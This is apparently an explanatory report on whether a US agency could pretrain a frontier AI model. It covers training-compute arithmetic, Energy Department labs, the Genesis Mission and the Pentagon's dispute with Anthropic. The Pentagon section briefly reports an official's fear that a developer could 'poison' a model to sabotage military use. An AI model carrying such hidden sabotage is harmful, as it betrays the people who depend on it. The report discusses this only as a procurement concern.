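# Could the US Government Train a Frontier AI Model? Likely First Agencies, Budgets, Procurement and Timing

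## What a frontier-scale training run requires, and what counts as government doing one

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, computers adjust these weights little by little as they work through trillions of words of text and other data. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, starts from random weights, and later stages turn the result into something people can use. Training one of the most capable models takes a building full of specialised chips and lasts months. Five private developers lead this work in the United States: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

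The federal government buys from these companies, pays for research and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, which it built for science and nuclear weapons work. There is no public record of it pretraining a model of comparable size. Whether an agency could, and which would be first, depends partly on simple arithmetic and partly on what counts as a government training run.

### Counting the operations

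Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Four quantities give it:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the H100's peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles that speed. No chip sustains its peak, because it spends some time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. The share of the peak that a run achieves, called utilisation, ranges from 20% to 60% according to the study, and is commonly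 30% to 40%. Large runs usually last two to four months.

A private cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips would peak at 2 × 10^20 operations per second and, at 35% utilisation, perform 7 × 10^19. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, gives the same figure, 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. But in a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, compared with 432 million for the hypothetical cluster. To reach the same total in fewer hours, xAI's chips would have had to average about 56% of their 16-bit peak, or 28% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch drew its inputs largely from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, so the total is reliable to within an order of magnitude and perhaps not much better.

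A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights active at each step by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that this method and the chip-based one differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. The chip-based method is more useful for judging a government computer, because an outsider can work out the largest run the machine could support without knowing anything about the model.

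### The private frontier in late 2026

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Data centers have grown too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic share first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

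Ranking the sites by computing capacity changes the order and puts Colossus 2 first, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The rankings may differ partly because the sites use different chips and partly because of errors in the estimates. Epoch estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that Abilene holds the equivalent of about a million H100s and cost $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

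A single training run may use only part of a site that size, because the operator may divide it among many jobs, including answering customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site and called the run its largest so far, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as the company's first run above 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of plans to bring 400,000 online.

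The reports leave out the run's duration, number format and utilisation, so its total FLOP can't be calculated from them. Any of the three could change the total substantially. If 100,000 chips each did the work of two and a half H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the run would take about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4. If the chips worked in 8-bit numbers, the total would double.

This is normal for closed models. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops at mid-2025, gives no compute figure for several closed systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch can sometimes infer compute from a model's test scores, but in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Fivefold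 growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run of late 2026 above 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation that no public estimate confirms.

### Fixed thresholds and a moving one

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer must test it and report on it. US rules have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model."

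A fixed compute threshold is easy to check against, but it goes out of date quickly. Epoch's list already had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold repeatedly.

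A training run is "frontier-scale" if it uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run known at the time, the cut-off Epoch uses when it counts models near the frontier. The threshold therefore rises as the largest runs grow. A government run of 10^26 FLOP would qualify now, since it would be a fifth the size of Grok 4, the largest known run. After two more years of fivefold annual growth, the same run would be less than 1% of the largest and would no longer qualify, though the US legal threshold, which is fixed, would still treat it the same way.

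The definition's weakness is that it counts only known training runs. Measured against Grok 4, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 18,000 H100s could reach in 90 days. Those chips are roughly 1% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. If one of the closed 2026 models used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the real threshold would be six times as high. An agency could therefore meet the known threshold while being further behind than anyone outside the companies could tell.

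No US government body is publicly known to have met even the easier bar, and none appears as a developer on Epoch's list of models above 10^25. The closest to a state developer on the list is Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, whose model Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^25, a low-precision estimate.

### What else a run needs

**Power.** Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 consumed 310 gigawatt-hours, which would average about 144 megawatts over 90 days. Under Epoch's assumptions, the GPUs use about two-fifths of that power, and the rest goes to other computing hardware, cooling and power conversion. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build.

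**Data.** Developers train a large model on dozens of trillions of tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. High-quality human text is getting scarce, so companies increasingly add text generated by other models. Government holds rich but specialised scientific and classified data, and a general-purpose model also needs a large and varied supply of ordinary writing and code.

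**Engineers.** Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the training run has to survive each failure. Most people who have kept a run of that size going for months work at the companies that have done one.

**Experiments before the main run.** Experiments are the input that is hardest to infer from chip counts. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, data generation and other research. Final runs took 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

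A latecomer might need less, since it can copy what the leaders have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share supports this but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Epoch estimates that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million; at OpenAI's ratio, the research computing around a run of that size would cost about $5 billion. Spending more can save only some of the time. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, point out that developers work up to a much larger run through a sequence of scaling experiments and "derisking runs", and that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected.

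After pretraining, developers train the model further, often by having it attempt problems and rewarding successful attempts. This stage has grown so fast that a newer model doesn't always use more total training compute than an older one. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier. This stage also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because much of the work is generating answers.

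### Five things "government builds its own AI" could mean

Imagine the headline "Government Builds Its Own AI". A reporter could write it, without quite lying, about any of these events:

1. **An agency uses a company's model.** Staff type questions into a commercial model through a portal with the agency's seal on it. The model runs in the company's data centre or a cloud provider's, and government has bought a subscription.
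2. **An agency hosts the weights.** The company copies its finished model onto a government computer, perhaps one with no connection to the internet, so that staff can use it with secret material. Government now runs the model, but all the training happened elsewhere.
3. **An agency fine-tunes the model.** Its staff train a company's model further on, say, decades of materials-science results. They do carry out some training, on a far smaller body of data than the one the company started with.
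4. **An agency pays a company to pretrain on government computers.** Public money and public machines produce a new model from random values. The company's engineers choose the design, run the job and carry the experience home with them.
5. **An agency pretrains in-house.** Public employees or national-laboratory staff do the whole job, on computers that government owns or controls.

Only the last of these produces a government-trained model. If an agency paid a company to pretrain a model on federal hardware, the run could still be frontier-scale, and many people would reasonably call it a government project, but the agency would depend on the same company for the next run. Fine-tuning an existing model falls far short of qualifying. Epoch uses similar reasoning in its own counts, treating the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training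 V3 further.

Work at the national laboratories counts as in-house, even though contractors operate nearly all of them and most of the scientists there are not federal employees. Control over the chips matters more than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, train their own models but own very little of the hardware they use. If a company builds a data centre on federal land, such as an Energy Department site, and fills it with its own chips, the government is only its landlord, and a model trained there would not count as the government's.

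### The agencies

Most of the discussion concerns a short list of federal bodies.

- **The Department of Energy** has 17 national laboratories and the largest openly known government supercomputers. Within it, the **National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)** is responsible for nuclear weapons and for the laboratories that design them.
- **The Pentagon** (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) has by far the largest budget on this list. Its chief digital and AI office works to bring AI into use across the armed forces.
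- **The intelligence agencies**, among them the National Security Agency and the CIA, spend through classified budgets, so an outsider could miss a large computer there.
- **The National Science Foundation** pays for university research, including computers that academics share.
- **The Commerce Department** contains the federal standards institute, which tests companies' models, and the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips.

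The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* outlines the department's role in AI. It describes tests of models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, partnerships with private developers to build data centres on the department's land, and a planned platform that will join the department's computers, scientific data and experimental facilities. It does not list pretraining a general-purpose model among these activities.

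On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, Eastern Eye reported. The order names no new technology. Days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The group has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role government should play in managing it.

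## The case that the Energy Department's laboratories will be first

The case for the Energy Department starts with the computers and staff its laboratories already have. The laboratories run the largest publicly known computers in the federal government, and their staff have spent decades spreading single calculations over thousands of processors. Contractors employ most of those staff, so the laboratories can pay computational scientists outside the civil-service scales that bind other agencies. The department has roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Energy department launches 'Genesis Mission' to transform American science and innovation*.

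The laboratories also hold data that companies can't download, including results from particle accelerators, decades of simulation output and classified records of nuclear weapons work. An agency starting from nothing would need years to assemble comparable machines, people and data.

The laboratories also have a motive, because scientists who use a closed commercial model can't examine its weights or be sure of keeping one version for years. In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), Misha Laskin compares science on a closed model to doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. Laskin runs Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), and he was announcing a deal to supply the laboratories. He therefore has a commercial interest, but a weapons designer or a climate modeller could make the same complaint.

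Finally, the department has a presidential order that explicitly mentions model training. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, judged that the effort "plays to DOE's strengths" and gives government a chance to build its own expertise.

### How the idea reached the President

The laboratories were asking for this work well before the order. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security that laboratory staff published in 2023. The report covered six areas, from software engineering to the control of complex machines. One was foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The staff wanted new foundation models dedicated to science and national security, and thought building them would take a "moonshot" effort.

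Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the report's lead organisers, presented the proposal to the Senate. He argued that only the Energy Department and NNSA, its nuclear weapons arm, could do this kind of research with a strong focus on science and security. He expected an initiative several times the size of the department's Exascale Computing Project, which had cost $1.8 billion and produced the first US computer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. Stevens hoped for funding as early as fiscal 2024. The chair of the department's computing advisory committee thought the initiative would need a special appropriation, because Congress had just capped ordinary spending.

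In 2024 the department named the idea FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). The plan included building and training large scientific models at the laboratories. Senators introduced a bill to authorise the plan, but Congress did not pass it.

Peer-Timo Bremer, a computer scientist at Lawrence Livermore, later pitched the project as "Manhattan Project II" in *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides that predates the order launching the Genesis Mission. He promised results by 2028, listed $265 million in start-up funds, $115 million of it from NNSA, and asked for "executive demand for activation and funding now". The activation came with the order that November, and the order's opening paragraph also makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

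### What the order directs

President Trump signed the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on 24 November 2025. It calls for a platform that will use federal scientific data "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents to test new hypotheses". The platform must include computers "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a finished model) and offer "domain-specific foundation models" across the sciences it covers.

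A supporter of the laboratories can fairly read this as an instruction to train models, but the order sets no size requirement. A scientific foundation model trained on protein structures or weather records might use a tiny fraction of the computing that went into Grok 4, the largest known training run. The department could satisfy the order with dozens of such models without ever attempting a general-purpose one.

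Nearly all the deadlines apply to the Energy Secretary, which also suggests that the department's laboratories will be first. The exception gives the President's science adviser 30 days to review the Secretary's list of challenges and coordinate an expanded list.

| Days after the order | Date | What the Secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
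| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Identify first data and model assets, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 365 | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President on progress, then yearly |

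The Secretary could meet every one of these dates without pretraining anything. Much of the order also depends on Congress providing the money.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge of the mission. The President's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Laboratory staff run the technical work under Gil. A later version of Bremer's Livermore slides, *A National Security AI Platform* (2026), lists Brian Spears of Livermore as technical director in February 2026 and Stevens as his deputy. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) reports that Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was interim technical director by October. Corley had been one of two scientists leading the mission's work on models.

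### The first year

Gil's team showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. After several delays, the audience saw a recorded video, and some felt let down, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Much of the engineering had gone into a single sign-on, which lets people from different laboratories, universities and companies into the same system. Scientists can then use laboratory datasets and simulation agents (programs in which a model sets up and runs simulations).

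The centrepiece is the Model Access Gateway. A user picks a model, generates a digital key and starts sending it work, with "no waiting on procurement", according to the video. This could save a physicist months of paperwork. The gateway gives access to existing models, including the leading companies' products.

Companies have been part of the mission from the start. In December 2025 the department announced agreements of varying strength with 24 of them. Oracle's is non-binding and Nvidia's is a memorandum of understanding, while Anthropic has a multi-year partnership to supply AI tools and technical help (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). In February 2026 the department set up a consortium for companies, universities and laboratories to pool expertise.

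By the July summit, the consortium's members had committed more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). In October, the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. By November, Gil put the total at $2.5 billion.

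The research consists of 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals. The first 278 awards, announced in July, went mostly to small teams. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger awards added in October. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulated twin of its fusion device. Fermilab will design microchips for extreme cold and radiation. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, partly so that researchers can train models on it.

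Some of these teams will certainly train models, but the awards are far too small for a frontier-scale run. The department had allocated $250 million by July, an average of about $900,000 per award, and its largest single project was a three-year, $60 million effort in nuclear energy. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a training run a tenth the size would cost about $49 million, not counting the experiments that precede it.

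### NNSA's part

On 1 December 2025, within a week of the order, NNSA responded by asking model developers, cloud companies and universities how it might develop and run AI on classified systems, prepare its data for training and improve models. NNSA (2025) wanted partners to help it create "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The Department of Energy's *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a similar request that its Office of Science issued that week, covered scientific data from across the laboratories.

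Both requests concern training, and NNSA's is the clearest sign that someone in the weapons complex wants to train models, not just subscribe to them. NNSA probably has specialised models in mind. The United States no longer tests nuclear explosives, so weapons scientists depend on simulations, and they increasingly use AI to imitate the slowest ones. In a request about its future computers, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected simulations to generate the training data for "the vast majority of AI use cases", because in many of NNSA's fields no other source is large enough. Bremer's earlier slides include a warning that language models will not meet many of these simulation needs.

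The weapons laboratories have turned to companies for general reasoning models. In January 2025, Los Alamos announced that it would move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and run OpenAI's models there (The Washington Times, 2025). Los Alamos would be hosting models that OpenAI had already pretrained.

NNSA has also presented a first result, a national security product called Aires Tide that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia designed and demonstrated using Genesis tools. NNSA claims it cost a fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and took a seventh of the time. If those figures hold up, they are a good argument for using AI in engineering, but they have little bearing on whether NNSA would pretrain a large model.

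### Mostly a way to use models?

The platform, the pledges and the awards all look like parts of a programme for using AI. Bremer's 2026 slides list industry's contributions as "frontier model tokens" (paid use of companies' best models), cloud credits, engineers' time, custom solutions and hardware. He summarises the division of labour as "DOE starts where industry stops". Companies supply models that reason well, and the laboratories connect them to scientific instruments and data.

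The department can't spend the $2.4 billion pledge on training runs, although that sum would cover nearly five the size of Grok 4's. Part of the pledge is access to tools and models, and credits for using one company's model don't buy chip time to train another. The published breakdown is by company, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total is raw computing. A developer such as OpenAI also has little reason to donate computing for a competing model. Nvidia and AMD, which together pledged more than 60% of the total, might be more willing to help because they make their money from chips.

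A frontier-scale run would also conflict with the goal of sharing computing time widely. Gil told an audience at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November that his objective is "to give enough compute to the whole community", so that no scientist has to go without, according to MeriTalk. A frontier-scale run needs one team to take over a large part of a machine for months while everyone else waits. A director with 297 projects to support would need a strong reason to allow that.

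Supporters of the laboratories can answer that using AI models helps prepare a laboratory to train them. Pretraining would also require it to clean up its data, write scientific tests for models and learn to run long AI jobs. Bremer's plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 includes "pre- and post-training workloads" (post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining), although he doesn't give their size. He also places "specialized frontier AI models" between industry's general models and the department's science. This is the best documentary evidence that the technical staff intend to pretrain something, but it is one line in a slide deck.

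Gil has encouraged the more modest reading. He said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that discussion of the mission is "sometimes … overly centric on the AI", when the point is "AI for something". In the same interview, he promised to show the department's work on curating data to train "next generation" AI. Later that month, he spoke at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes his hope of training language models on the laboratories' simulation data, and adds that the work would depend on access to Silicon Valley companies' large AI computers. Gil wants new models, but he has not publicly committed the laboratories to pretraining a general-purpose one themselves.

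### The one model with a size and a date

The department plans to build a large scientific model, Genesis-Science-1, which it announced at the July summit with Arcee AI, a small American developer of open-weight models. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model planned for release before the end of 2026. The model is supposed to run long scientific computing jobs, such as repairing old code or restarting a simulation that stopped halfway. Gil called it "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

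According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company handles the computing, training data preparation, pretraining, post-training and release. Laboratory scientists supply material, define realistic tasks, design tests and check the results. Genesis-Science-1 is therefore not a government-trained model. Nor is it a case of an agency paying a company to pretrain on government computers, since Arcee also obtains the computers.

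It may also fall short of frontier scale, depending on how many weights are active at each step and how many tokens Arcee uses. Training on 30 trillion tokens with all trillion weights active at every step would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. But Arcee is building on its Trinity family, and the largest Trinity model so far is a sparse "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. With 50 billion active weights, the same data would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. Arcee hasn't said how many active weights or tokens it will use, so a sparse design is a guess, though a trillion-weight model that used most of its weights at once would be an unusual choice for a small company on a tight schedule.

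In August the Department of Energy (2026) invited organisations to supply scientific data for "future pretraining cycles", with new deadlines expected every three months. That implies a series of models. Argonne hosts the application portal, and officials, laboratory staff and outside experts will judge the contributions. After two or three rounds, the laboratories would know much more about the data that goes into a large model. They would still lack experience of running the training job, unless a later agreement gave them that work.

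The department's May deal with Reflection AI could lead to something closer to training a frontier model. The company will supply models that the laboratories can adapt, and Axios reports that it will use the department's computers as its models spread through Genesis projects. It is unclear whether that use will include pretraining. Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it signed the deal.

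### Argonne or Los Alamos?

If an Energy Department laboratory pretrains a frontier-scale model, it is more likely to be one of the science laboratories (Argonne, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and others) than one of NNSA's three (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). Argonne looks the most likely. It is due to host Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and fewer than 20,000 H100s could reach the known threshold in 90 days. Argonne also runs the open-models portal, and Stevens, who has argued for large scientific models since at least 2023, works there.

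The bigger reason is that a science laboratory can do the work outside a classified network. A general-purpose model learns mostly from ordinary, unclassified text and code. Training it on a classified network would require engineers with security clearances and exclude many of the company staff and academics whose help a first attempt would need. The laboratory can work with them and publish the result, which suits a mission that Gil describes as an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

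NNSA's laboratories have the stronger case for training a different kind of model, one that learns from weapons data. Outside developers can't simply take that data away and train on it, so the training has to happen inside secure facilities. The cheapest approach is to fine-tune an existing open-weight model there, or to train a smaller physics model on simulations. Neither would be a frontier-scale pretraining run. NNSA might go further if it came to distrust every company's weights, or if a company withdrew its models from weapons work.

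Outsiders might not find out if an Energy Department laboratory trained a frontier model. About 89% of Livermore's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that campaigns against that work. The group complains that Livermore, which leads ten of the first Genesis projects, has not disclosed how much money each will get, which facilities they will use or how they connect to classified programmes. A 90-day training run on a classified machine could be even harder to detect, although the computers are harder to hide, since Livermore has openly described its largest classified one, El Capitan.

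## The case that the military or an intelligence agency will be first

The Pentagon could pay for a frontier-scale training run more easily than the Energy Department could, because its budget is far larger. It has sought far more AI computing than any other agency, through the AI Arsenal proposal in its fiscal 2027 budget request. It also holds data that no company can buy, such as years of drone video, intercepted signals and records of military operations.

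The military has also had a motive since February 2026. Anthropic, whose model it was using in the war with Iran, refused to allow two kinds of use, and officials spent much of the year moving classified work to other companies' models. People who think the armed forces should own a model outright can now cite this as an example.

The Pentagon has also told Congress that it wants to train large models. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), described national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each, on federal land beside military power plants. They would let the Pentagon "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Smaller regional centres would fine-tune models for one theatre of war, for example on local dialects, and portable units would run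 the models on trucks and ships. Since Stanley assigns fine-tuning to the regional centres, the training he describes at the national ones is presumably something bigger than fine-tuning.

A 100-megawatt centre would be big enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's energy estimate for Grok 4 implies that the smallest frontier-scale run would take about 31 gigawatt-hours. The centre would use that much in about two weeks, or three if its engineers used the chips less efficiently.

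The same statement contains the best argument against this view. Stanley told the subcommittee that the Pentagon must "leverage – not compete with – commercial innovation". He noted that the leading AI companies raised over $120 billion in 2025, and concluded that his office shouldn't try to outspend them. The two passages are compatible if the Pentagon plans to buy general models and train its own only where the data is too secret to share. They are also compatible if companies' engineers do the training in the new centres, but then the government would not have trained the model itself.

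The CIA and the military divide their secrets into compartments, and analysts see only what their jobs require. A model trained on every compartment could repeat a file from one to a user cleared only for another. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) called this "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on too little data can't do its job. Agencies could train a separate model for each compartment, but those would probably be small, or fine-tuned copies of a larger one. Secret data is therefore a stronger reason to train in secure buildings than to train a very large model.

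### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. This account is Anthropic's own, from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The contract was worth up to $200 million.

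Anthropic's stated reason was that it considered Claude unsafe for those two purposes, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, a law firm's account of the case.

Pentagon officials gave their own reasons. They said they would use the model only lawfully, and that a supplier should not decide what the military does within the law. In Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said all four companies then under contract had to accept the same principle, and that only Anthropic was holding out. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered in March, he also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO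 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* (2026), he complained that the Pentagon had relied on "one primary provider".

The fear of sabotage is the only one of these reasons that strongly supports the government training its own model. The Pentagon can end its reliance on one company by hiring three more, and it can deal with unwanted limits on use by writing different contracts.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

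Michael was confident in March that the military could replace Claude within the six-month deadline, because the leading models were proving largely interchangeable. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, two weeks after the deadline, that the replacement was nearly complete. Scientific American explained that experienced users had learned by trial and error where Claude went wrong, and would now have to learn how its replacements fail.

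### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first on 27 August. She called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Officials later kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

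On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that this law concerns what the company does to its model, whatever its motive. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar the rest of government from using it.

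Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, by the same panel or by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

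The Pentagon will remain free to choose its suppliers whoever wins, as Lin stated. For the question of training, the reasoning in the two rulings matters more than who wins. Lin wrote in Anthropic's favour that Claude is no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model", meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. But a cautious general could combine this with Katsas's opinion and conclude that every company's model carries the same risk, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Adding suppliers would spread that risk but not remove it. If the Pentagon pretrained its own model, it wouldn't depend on an outside developer, although its own engineers couldn't fully inspect the model either.

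So far the Pentagon has spread its risk by signing agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. They include OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection AI, the open-weight developer that also supplies the Energy Department. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that all eight accepted "lawful operational use". That outcome looked less certain in February, when Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported, citing sources, that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. If two or three of these companies later withdrew their acceptance together, the argument for a government model would be much stronger than it was when Anthropic refused.

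The military also seems to have lost little access because of the ban. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release.

### "Multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments"

In March 2026 some outlets, relying on an interview Stanley gave to Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon was building its own models to replace Claude. Stanley said the Pentagon was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", that "engineering work has begun on these LLMs", and that they would be ready "very soon". *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* (Curry, 2026) gives the full quotation.

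"Government-owned" in that sentence describes the environments, meaning the computer networks. Stanley didn't claim that the government owned or had made the models. Moving a model "into" a network means installing it there. Installation also takes engineering work, since staff have to get the software running on a classified system, connect it to existing tools and test its security.

The timing also fits installing an existing model rather than training a new one. Pretraining a competitive model takes too long to be done "very soon" after losing a supplier, and the Pentagon had no known computer on which to do it. The confusion may come partly from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), which opens by describing the Pentagon as "working to develop alternatives" but mentions efforts to install a different model in the next paragraph.

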